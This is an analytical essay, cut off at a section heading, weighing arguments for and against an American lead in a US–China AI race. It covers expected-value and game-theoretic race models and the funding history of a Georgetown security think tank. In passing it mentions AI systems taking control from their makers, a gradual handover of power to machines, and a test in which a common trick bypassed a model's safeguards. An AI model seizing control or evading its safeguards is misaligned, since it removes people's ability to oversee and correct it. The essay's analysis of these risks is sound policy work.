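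Other critics doubt that the project is inevitable or wise. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that a government would struggle to stop a rival from copying the software that turns a model into an agent, because a few engineers can write it in months. A secret laboratory would therefore protect very little, and Washington would have to control the supply of chips instead. Nusca (2025) reported in *Alarms sound over a 'Manhattan Project' for superintelligent AI* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also opposed a crash programme, together with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. A congressional commission had recommended such a programme four months earlier. The three men warned that a rival might sabotage the project rather than wait to be overtaken. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner had also predicted a strong incentive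 to disable the enemy's data centres before it was too late.

### A lead that buys time

The part of the argument that appeals most to safety researchers is that the leader could use its lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner thinks making superintelligence safe may require slowing down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months, or moving a large share of compute from making models stronger to making them reliable. He thinks a two-year lead would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would not.

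He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The arms agreements of the 1980s worked, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain anything by secretly building a few more. An agreement to have none would be much less stable, since the first to cheat would dominate, and he thinks an AI treaty would be more like that. He would therefore have the United States wait until it has clearly won before offering China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on who may build superintelligence. He compares this to how America limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

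The nuclear record does not fit Aschenbrenner's plan very well. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and proposed international control of the technology. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when both had large arsenals. Aschenbrenner could answer that Soviet leaders in 1946 expected to catch up, and that the deal he proposes is meant for a rival that knows it can't. But such a deal requires an overwhelming lead, and China would have strong reason to stop the United States from getting one.

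### The entente strategy and how it changed

Most of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what AI could do for health, poverty and mental illness. His plan for dealing with rival states takes up a few paragraphs, and he offers it as a "current guess". Democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to win over more and more countries. Eventually their worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a footnote, he attributes roughly the same strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a think tank.

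Amodei wants democracies ahead there because autocracies could overpower them and could use AI to abuse their own people. He adds another important reason, time for safety work, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January. He argued in it that nobody could stop AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies paused. Denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He called the chip ban perhaps the most important single action available.

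In the January essay, Amodei is also much more worried about democracies. Among those who might use AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. He wants to forbid any government from using mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. He writes that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

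In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned these limits into conditions for joining a coalition. Members would share chips, defend one another and coordinate safety rules, and each would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Amodei's short passage about winning from twenty months earlier had become more like the outline of an alliance, with obligations for the United States too. But the proposal has no mechanism for expelling the United States for breaking the rules, and a coalition that depends on American chips could hardly do so.

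The security dilemma is a serious problem for both men's plans. In such a dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. The entente's members would seek military superiority, cut off China's supply of chips and try to isolate it. Amodei also imagines a superhuman AI adviser in everyone's pocket that would help dissidents take power away from dictators, who could not block it. He later proposes that democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official could reasonably read all this as a plan to remove the government.

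Aschenbrenner's offer to China, by contrast, includes a promise of noninterference. A negotiator in Beijing would have to guess which of the two policies America would follow once it was far ahead and China could no longer do much about it.

Defenders of the entente can reply that the dilemma applies to states that mainly want to be safe, and that if the Party wants to dominate others anyway, American restraint would only help it. Amodei notes, for example, that China is determined to build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells to it. But a country worried about being cut off would do the same, so this is weak evidence about Beijing's aims.

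A better reply is that some protective measures threaten China more than others. Guarding a model's weights only stops China from stealing them. Withholding chips slows China down. A swarm of drones that could find and destroy China's nuclear missiles would threaten the state's survival. The United States could guard its weights, debate whether to withhold chips, and give up the drones. This reply only partly defends Amodei's strategy, because that strategy openly aims at military superiority.

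### Whether anyone controls the winning system

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group works on AI safety, makes an objection in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) that would apply even if China had no reason to feel threatened. He thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, the winner would not end up stronger than the loser. Both would lose as soon as either built AGI, because the AI would take control from its makers.

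Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals such as finding drugs or driving cars. Governments would approve it as they approve aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to show that the risk was tiny, as nuclear engineers must quantify the chance of a meltdown. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as both did for medicines, and could later press other countries to follow.

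Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI, but denies that this is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He thinks careful training and testing give humanity good odds. A commenter on Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control or permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. The commenter suspected that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it, and considers it much more likely than an AI disaster. This is only a guess about Amodei's views, but it would explain why two people who both fear AI recommend opposite policies.

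Tegmark's plan depends on Chinese leaders also believing that nobody can yet control AGI. If they don't, American standards slow only American companies, which is Amodei's objection to a pause. Tegmark's best response is that a lead doesn't solve the control problem either, and gives the leader more time to work on it only if the leader slows down. Amodei admits that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. His plan resolves the tension if the lead is large, so the plan depends heavily on how large the lead can get.

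### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that policymakers could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the company's view, Chinese labs have talented researchers but too few chips, and stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. It argues that they would fall further behind if Washington stopped these practices. Anthropic also expects the gap to widen over time, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and stronger models then help to build their successors.

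In the first of its two scenarios, the US government acts, and an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, the US government does nothing and China stays a few months behind. China then puts AI to use faster than America does, in its economy, army and security services, and sells cheap systems around the world.

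Anthropic presents these scenarios as hypothetical and gives no calculation showing how closing loopholes would produce a lead of 12 months, let alone 24. The early evidence is not encouraging. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public American ones. This is not a full test, because companies in both countries may have better unreleased models, and the rule against renting restricted chips abroad was less than three weeks old. Still, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be four to eight times the gap he found.

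Anthropic also argues that a large lead would help with safety, partly because a close race weakens precautions and may make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but a lead over China does not protect an American company from competition at home. If Anthropic is two years ahead of DeepSeek and two months ahead of OpenAI, it still has only two months to spare. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and took it as a reason for a government project. Amodei would rely on common legal rules for companies in democracies, and in June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing, with power for the government to block dangerous models. Without something like that, nobody can use the lead over China to take more time on safety. Anthropic does not describe anyone using it that way either, and in its good scenario America's lead is still growing in 2028.

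The other claim is that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic argues that a lead brings influence, because a country that wants access to the best technology has a reason to cooperate and may pay more attention to its developer's safety methods. As evidence that Chinese labs need persuading, the company notes that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

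The test results show that Chinese labs had weaker safeguards, but not that a bigger American lead would make the labs listen. A country that is far behind may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it there, and may prefer to wait and negotiate after catching up, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Much depends on what the talks are about. A lead might do little harm to talks about stopping models from helping terrorists, because a lagging country loses nothing by learning how to do that. But a cap on the size of models would freeze its disadvantage in place. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of talks, and its claim is much more believable for the first than for the second.

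The company also has a commercial interest, since stopping distillation would protect its products from cheaper Chinese rivals. That is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Whose interests the authors appeal to

Aschenbrenner's language is the most national. He writes of what America must do and adds "all of humanity" near the end. But he says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can correct its mistakes, a reason that also applies outside America. He claims that America's interest and humanity's coincide, and spends little time considering where they might differ.

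Amodei starts from the interests of humanity as a whole. He writes that every human being is owed dignity and equality, and that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI. He too thinks that the two interests coincide, provided that democracies accept limits on themselves. *2028* reaches the same conclusion but is written for US policymakers. In its good scenario, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", which would benefit American AI companies but might not benefit everyone else.

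The critics disagree about whether America's interests conflict with humanity's. Tegmark argues that the entente is bad for American national security and that tool AI would serve both the country and the world. Deogin thinks the two interests do conflict, and grants that Aschenbrenner wants to improve the world for everyone but predicts that in practice his programme will look just like nationalism.

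Whether the interests coincide depends heavily on how the United States would behave with so much power. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to an aggressive American military. His January essay is less simple, since it ranks democracies as the second-greatest danger. But he still proposes to arm them first and restrain them by law, and he concedes that some of their safeguards are already eroding. One commenter in the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that Western governments face more checks than the Party does. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that even a fairly comfortable future under the Party would lose enormous value, because moral progress would stall. Both arguments are based on everyone's welfare, and both depend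 on the American checks surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

The same forum reply argues that people seldom face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often the choice is whether China gets it three to six months after America or six to twelve. A delay like that might protect Americans or Taiwan, but it does little for people in China, whose government would soon have the technology. This is awkward for Amodei in particular, because he wants to help them too. He recognises that a balance of power between countries would leave each government free to repress its own citizens. To help the Chinese people in the way he hopes, the coalition would need enough power to change how Beijing governs, which is what would make Beijing feel most threatened.

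Amodei's bargain could also harm people in China. Under the entente strategy, a country receives all of AI's benefits once its government stops competing with the democracies. Until then, patients in China might wait for medicines because of a decision by leaders who, as Amodei himself says, give them no voice. The coalition could avoid this by withholding chips but still selling the medicines, though Amodei doesn't say whether it would.

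## What race models and expected-value reasoning imply

People on both sides of the argument about an American lead appeal to the size of the lead, how much each country dreads losing, and how much danger a race adds. A simple mathematical model relates these quantities and supports part of each side's case, because a bigger lead and less hostility both make disaster less likely. The model doesn't settle whether someone who cares equally about everyone should want the United States to race, because that depends on how much riskier a race is than the alternative and how good a future led by China would be.

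### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known model of an AI race. It came out more than ten years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued for an American lead. The paper names no countries, and its competitors are "teams", which could be companies or governments.

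Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, everyone faces a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems come too late.

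A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures only how bad the rival's victory looks to the team, so it doesn't require hatred. Someone who cares deeply about Chinese people, and thinks that a victory for their government would mean permanent dictatorship, has an enmity close to 1.

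Suppose there are two teams, each knows exactly how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − D. Winning like that is worth almost s − D to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by how much the follower values that outcome. So the follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

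s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The highest safety that the follower will not undercut is therefore D/e, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the case where all teams know each other's capabilities.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

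With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety. When enmity is 1, the follower gets no benefit from the leader's success and will undercut any leader whose safety is above 0.2.

A hawk can point out that doubling the lead cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. Someone who wants better relations with China can reply that reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 cuts it from 80% to 50%, with no change in the lead. Both are right, but one policy can change both the lead and enmity. Suppose chip controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also convince Beijing that America means to keep China down, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk then rises from 50% to about 63%. Nobody has measured enmity, so we can't say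 whether the real controls work like this. But a hawk who accepts the model has a selfish reason to care what China thinks of American intentions.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation above. So while the United States is ahead, the enmity that matters is China's, meaning how bad an American victory looks to Beijing. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would presumably increase that enmity, while Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would reduce it if Chinese leaders believed it.

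D is also the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality, so a lead over China does not reduce the risk when two American companies are almost level. Extra competitors raise the risk. If enmity is 1, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

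### Whether rivals should know about each other

The paper's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose total safety. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rival has little reason to think that cutting corners would win it the race, but one that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how many precautions to drop to get ahead.

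Teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, including its own.

EA Forum's reference page *AI race* warns that spreading this result, which could be read as a reason for American labs to keep China in the dark, could encourage a culture of secrecy and make it harder for rivals to trust each other. Newer work also gives reasons against secrecy. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep scaling up their technology, where every step adds to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built and adds no further risk. If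 each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and is sure that the other is rational, both stop. If they are only moderately sure of each other's rationality, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and the model doesn't determine which. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising Fudenberg and Koh's research, adds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

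The results differ because the competitors learn different things. The older model has one round, and a team learns how strong its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep watching each other, and each can learn that the other has stopped. An ideal inspection system would reveal whether China and the United States were keeping their promises without revealing how close the race was. That is hard in practice because an inspector who looks at a data centre will probably learn something about both.

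### What the model takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues say that their model is simplified, and some of the simplifications bear directly on the dispute about China.

The assumption that helps hawks most is that the leader spends its entire lead on safety. In the model, the leader has no other use for its lead, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real company can use a lead to win customers, and a real government can use it to build weapons. If the leader uses only half of a 0.4 lead for precautions, its lead is effectively 0.2 for safety purposes. So the model shows how much safety a lead could provide, which may be much more than it provides in practice.

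The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own systems are. In reality, a developer may think its AI is 95% safe when the true figure is 50%. It will then stop taking precautions long before it runs out of time, so more time won't help unless the developer can tell that it needs it.

Precautions always slow development in the model, but some safety work makes a product better, since few customers want an AI that ignores instructions. The model also stops at the point where somebody wins. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on gwern.net, asks people who favour a race what the winner should do next. A country that gets AGI a year or two before China must either stop China from catching up or let it happen. A plan that aims only to get there first is therefore incomplete. Aschenbrenner does propose a next step, which is to offer China a deal from a position of strength.

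### When an impartial person would choose a race

The race model only predicts how self-interested teams behave. To decide what an outsider should hope for, we need to compare the outcomes of racing and cooperating, counting everyone's welfare in each.

The following numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose a safe future is worth 1 if the United States leads it and v if China does, where v can take any value, and a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that a race has a 40% risk of disaster and that the United States leads in 80% of the safe outcomes. Cooperation has a 20% risk of disaster, and each country leads in half of the safe outcomes.

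- Racing gives a 48% chance of a safe American-led future and a 12% chance of a safe Chinese-led one, so it is worth 0.48 + 0.12v.
- Cooperating gives a 40% chance of each, so it is worth 0.40 + 0.40v.

Racing raises the chance of a safe American-led future by eight percentage points and lowers the chance of a safe Chinese-led one by 28. Racing is therefore better only if 0.08 is more than 0.28v, which means v must be below about 0.29. Only someone who places very little value on a safe Chinese-led future would choose to race on these numbers.

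Nothing in this calculation gives extra weight to Americans. A strict cosmopolitan who puts v at 0.1 should want a race, and one who puts it at 0.5 should want cooperation. The answer is even more sensitive to the danger of racing:

| Disaster risk if the countries race | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 |

If the risk is 30%, a person could think a Chinese-led future more than half as good as an American one and still favour the race. If the risk is 50%, they would have to think a Chinese-led future worse than a disaster to favour the race. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than twenty percentage points, so when two people argue about the Chinese government, their disagreement may come from different views about how hard AI is to control.

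### A calculation that favours racing

The illustrative calculation assumes that the United States can choose cooperation on its own, although China would have to agree. niplav (2024) addressed this problem in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. Frustrated by vague arguments on the subject, niplav wrote a simulation and was surprised by its conclusion. The simulation drew each uncertain number at random many thousands of times and averaged the results.

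In niplav's model, extinction is worth 0 and safe AI from an international consortium is worth 1. If the countries race and the United States wins, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and the outcome is worth 0.95 on average if there is no catastrophe. If China wins the race, the risk is 20% and the value is 0.8. If the United States drops out and China builds AI at its own pace, the risk is 15% and the value is 0.85. Racing has a slightly higher expected value than dropping out, 0.754 against 0.722.

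Racing comes out ahead here, even though niplav rates a Chinese-led future more than four fifths as highly as an American one, because "not racing" means leaving China to build the AI alone. When niplav gave the United States a 10% chance of persuading China to join the consortium, which has only a 2% risk, racing kept a tiny advantage, but at 20% it lost. The figures imply a break-even point of about 13%. The case for racing in this model therefore depends on whether the chance of an agreement is nearer 10% or 15%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

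The break-even point also moves a lot when the inputs change. The averages imply that the United States won only about 53% of the simulated races, because the program drew the two countries' finishing dates separately, which niplav admits is a flaw. If the United States won 80%, racing would be worth about 0.81, and an agreement would need a 35% chance to be the better bet. But niplav puts the risk of catastrophe at about 55% and used 10% for the sake of argument. If the odds of every risk in the model rise by the same factor, an agreement needs only about a 7% chance.

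niplav's post is still useful, because it identifies what people should be arguing about. Someone who thinks a deal with China is hopeless is comparing an American lead with a Chinese one. Someone who thinks a deal is fairly likely is comparing a dangerous race with a safer project. They can agree about everything else, including the value of Chinese lives, and come to opposite conclusions.

### How good a Chinese-led future would be

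Forum writers have disagreed at length about v. niplav set it high, partly because most people in China work, see their friends and look after their children, and niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifetime to avoid living like that. niplav also credits the country with lifting a vast number of people out of poverty, but treats the persecution of the Uyghurs as a glaring exception. niplav also thinks there is a 35% chance that the people controlling American AI would stop listening to the public and take power for themselves.

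In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a 2025 forum post, OscarD starts from some similar views but firmly prefers America. He expects ordinary welfare under the Party to be fairly high. A government that nobody can overthrow might allow more free speech than today's does, though he admits that secure dictatorships have rarely loosened control, and superintelligence might fix the economic failures of central planning. But the best futures may require moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and he thinks an open society is much more likely to find them. Taiwan's record suggests to him that the obstacle is the Party, not Chinese culture.

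OscarD thinks the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical. Even so, v need not be close to zero, because an American-led future might not be excellent either. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 times as much as a comfortable one, and has a 10% chance under American leadership and a 5% chance under Chinese leadership. Then v is about 0.55, and the illustrative calculation favours cooperation. For v to fall below 0.29, the Chinese chance would have to be about 2%, so OscarD needs to show that America is around five times as likely to reach the excellent future. That might be true, but his evidence, such as the West's stronger record in moral philosophy and its greater attention to animals, is better support for America being more likely to reach that future than for a factor of five.

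The replies to OscarD's post were mixed. One commenter, whose family had suffered under the Party, was torn but leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future, partly because belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. Another had run a survey on the subject and found that about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed creating endless, unbearable suffering for people who deserved it, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. As the commenter said, online surveys about such strange questions are unreliable. Still, the replies raise the possibility that some futures could be worse than extinction. If so, v could be negative, and a high risk of disaster would no longer rule out a race.

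In an earlier forum thread, *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to*, one commenter would prefer an American victory because China has so little respect for personal freedom, and fears a permanent totalitarian world government. The same commenter wants more cooperation with China. These views are consistent, since anyone who puts v between 0.29 and 1 in the illustrative calculation prefers an American-led future and still does better by cooperating.

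A commenter from Hong Kong raised the separate problem of time. A political system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 of them. American democracy may be healthier than China's system today, but over a long enough period the two could end up in much the same place, which would push v towards 1. The reply is that advanced AI might lock in its makers' values, and then it matters a lot who they are. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks what life would be like in each system for a non-citizen. This question should matter to an impartial person, since more than three quarters of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese, and American courts and elections protect Americans much better than they protect anyone else.

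Other arguments are about which country would be more careful, which affects the risk of disaster but not v. niplav and OscarD both think China would be more likely to lose control of its AI, because concern about the problem is less widespread there. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that a government obsessed with keeping power has strong reason to fear AI that could take it away. The post cites Beijing's reluctance to accept Nvidia's H200 chips and Chinese court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Both suggest that the government will put other goals ahead of speed, though wanting a domestic chip industry is different from fearing rogue AI.

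The post acknowledges the weakness of its argument. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. A Chinese engineer who noticed something alarming would have to hope that a superior wanted to hear it, while an American engineer could go to the newspapers. The post ends ambivalent, but still slightly in favor of an American win.

### The academic case against racing

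Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start by granting the assumptions of those who support racing, namely that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or probably will. On this view, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both race than if neither does. The paper then adjusts the payoffs in three steps.

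| Outcome for one country | As racers see it | Counting the dangers | Doubting domination | Adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers include an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI obey its makers would remove only the takeover. Having several dangers matters because they add up. Five independent risks of 5% each combine to about 23%, and if racing doubled each of them to 10%, the total would be 41%. (These percentages are illustrative; the paper gives none.)

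A race would also undermine safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is useful only if the developer can then stop. If progress is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models. A hawk would answer that a lead allows a developer to stop, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can get a large enough lead. To dominate a rival, a country might need AI fifteen generations ahead, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre long before then. An intelligence explosion could produce a gap that large, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

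This is the best part of the paper, and it is stronger than the table suggests. If the winner can't dominate the loser, losing is less bad, so the payoff when only the rival races should be above 0, but the table leaves it at 0.

The last step is weaker. After the third column, a country gets 3 whether it races alone or neither side races, and it still does better by racing if the rival does. The paper is right that racing is no longer always better, but it is still never worse than holding back. The game changes when the payoff for neither country racing rises from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Two countries can both hold back without cooperating on anything, so that step assumes much of what the paper needs to prove.

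With the final payoffs, the countries face a stag hunt, a game in which each does best to cooperate if it trusts the other to. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. That threshold depends on the exact payoff numbers, which the paper warns against relying on. The paper also takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, a case it describes as unrealistic but which many hawks see as the one that matters. It argues that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that the United States could use agreements and perhaps deterrence to discourage it further. Its support for deterrence is lukewarm because threats against data centres could escalate into a nuclear crisis.

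*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues, fills part of this gap. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that can be far worse than losing. If both governments fear catastrophe enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race, much as Armstrong and colleagues found.

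In the model, the leader can also pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. American opponents of a pause expect China to do this. Whether they are right depends on how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, which evidence and conversation might change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their arguments also defeat the cosmopolitan moral case for racing, which is that the world would be much better off if America won. This usually follows, because a selfish country has more to lose from a rival's victory than an impartial observer does, so if racing is wrong for the country, it should be wrong for the observer too. But an American nationalist might tolerate Chinese dominance abroad if Americans were left in peace, while a cosmopolitan like OscarD, who is thinking about trillions of future people, could consider the same outcome a catastrophe.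 Such cosmopolitans can have a stronger reason to race than nationalists do.

The paper's target is also narrower than it first appears, because it defines racing as acting mainly to get AGI sooner than others. That means both refusing to slow yourself down and trying to slow your rivals, and many safety advocates support only the second. Amodei, for example, wants to deny China chips, but he also wants mandatory testing of American models. The paper's warnings about haste apply fully to a crash programme, but much less to chip controls combined with strict rules at home. They do show that the strict rules are essential, because without them the US would be slowing China but not itself, and so racing.

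### Losing, war and loss of control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned scholars of international relations about three risks: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They think scholars have neglected the loss of control, although it could be the worst of the three.

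It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, and leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might alarm Beijing at least as much as those missiles alarmed Washington. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to begin.

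One objection to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to buy time for safety is that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has the same weakness. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan would also require China to do nothing while the United States built something that could overpower it.

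Their claim that only Washington is promoting a race is less convincing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. That may still be true of the government, but leading Chinese companies now openly say they are pursuing AGI. The paper also cites America's loosening of chip controls as evidence that the country was not consistently racing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened those controls the following month.

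Their most practical proposal is for the United States to share what it learns about making AI safe, even without an agreement and whatever China's intentions, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

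In the race model, sharing safety methods could reduce the risk substantially. If better methods halve the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the follower must drop twice as many precautions to make up the same gap, and the highest safety level it won't undercut doubles. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 80% to 60%. Doubling the lead would reduce the risk by the same amount, but sharing safety methods does so without making China feel more threatened. However, some methods for making an AI follow instructions also make it more useful, unlike a permissive action link, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Sharing those methods could shrink the lead, so the United States would do best to start with methods that help only with safety, such as tests for dangerous behaviour.

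## The record of funding, staffing and lobbying

The chip controls came out of a few White House offices, whereas race models treat the United States as a single player that picks a strategy. Several of the officials who worked on the controls had come from a think tank created with AI safety money. Public records show in unusual detail who paid whom and who went to work where, but not that the money led to the policy. In fact, the funder said it created the think tank because Washington already cared too much about staying ahead.

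### A safety funder creates a security think tank

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years, large by its standards, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it wanted policymakers to have good advice on AI before they made big decisions about it. It also thought that people in national security often confused technological superiority with safety. A country with the best AI in the world can still suffer a terrible accident with it, or end up in an arms race or a crisis where each side fears that it must strike first or lose its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such risks "much worse".

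The funder also listed risks of the grant, including that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice and that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that it prompted premature regulation. The funder did not list the risk that CSET's own staff would recommend holding China back and thereby feed the rivalry. In hindsight, that is a serious omission, whatever one thinks of the chip controls.

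CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had worked in global health, co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on cultured meat, and studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018.

His team was just as mixed. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI. William Hannas had been a leading CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, and his interest in China did not come from effective altruists. Ben Buchanan had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book about how governments frighten each other by breaking into foreign networks to protect their own.

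Open Philanthropy considered Matheny so important to CSET that it said it would need to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. Its grants to CSET then totaled almost $102 million, including $8 million from January 2021. Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered and decided that CSET could manage without him.

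### From CSET to the White House

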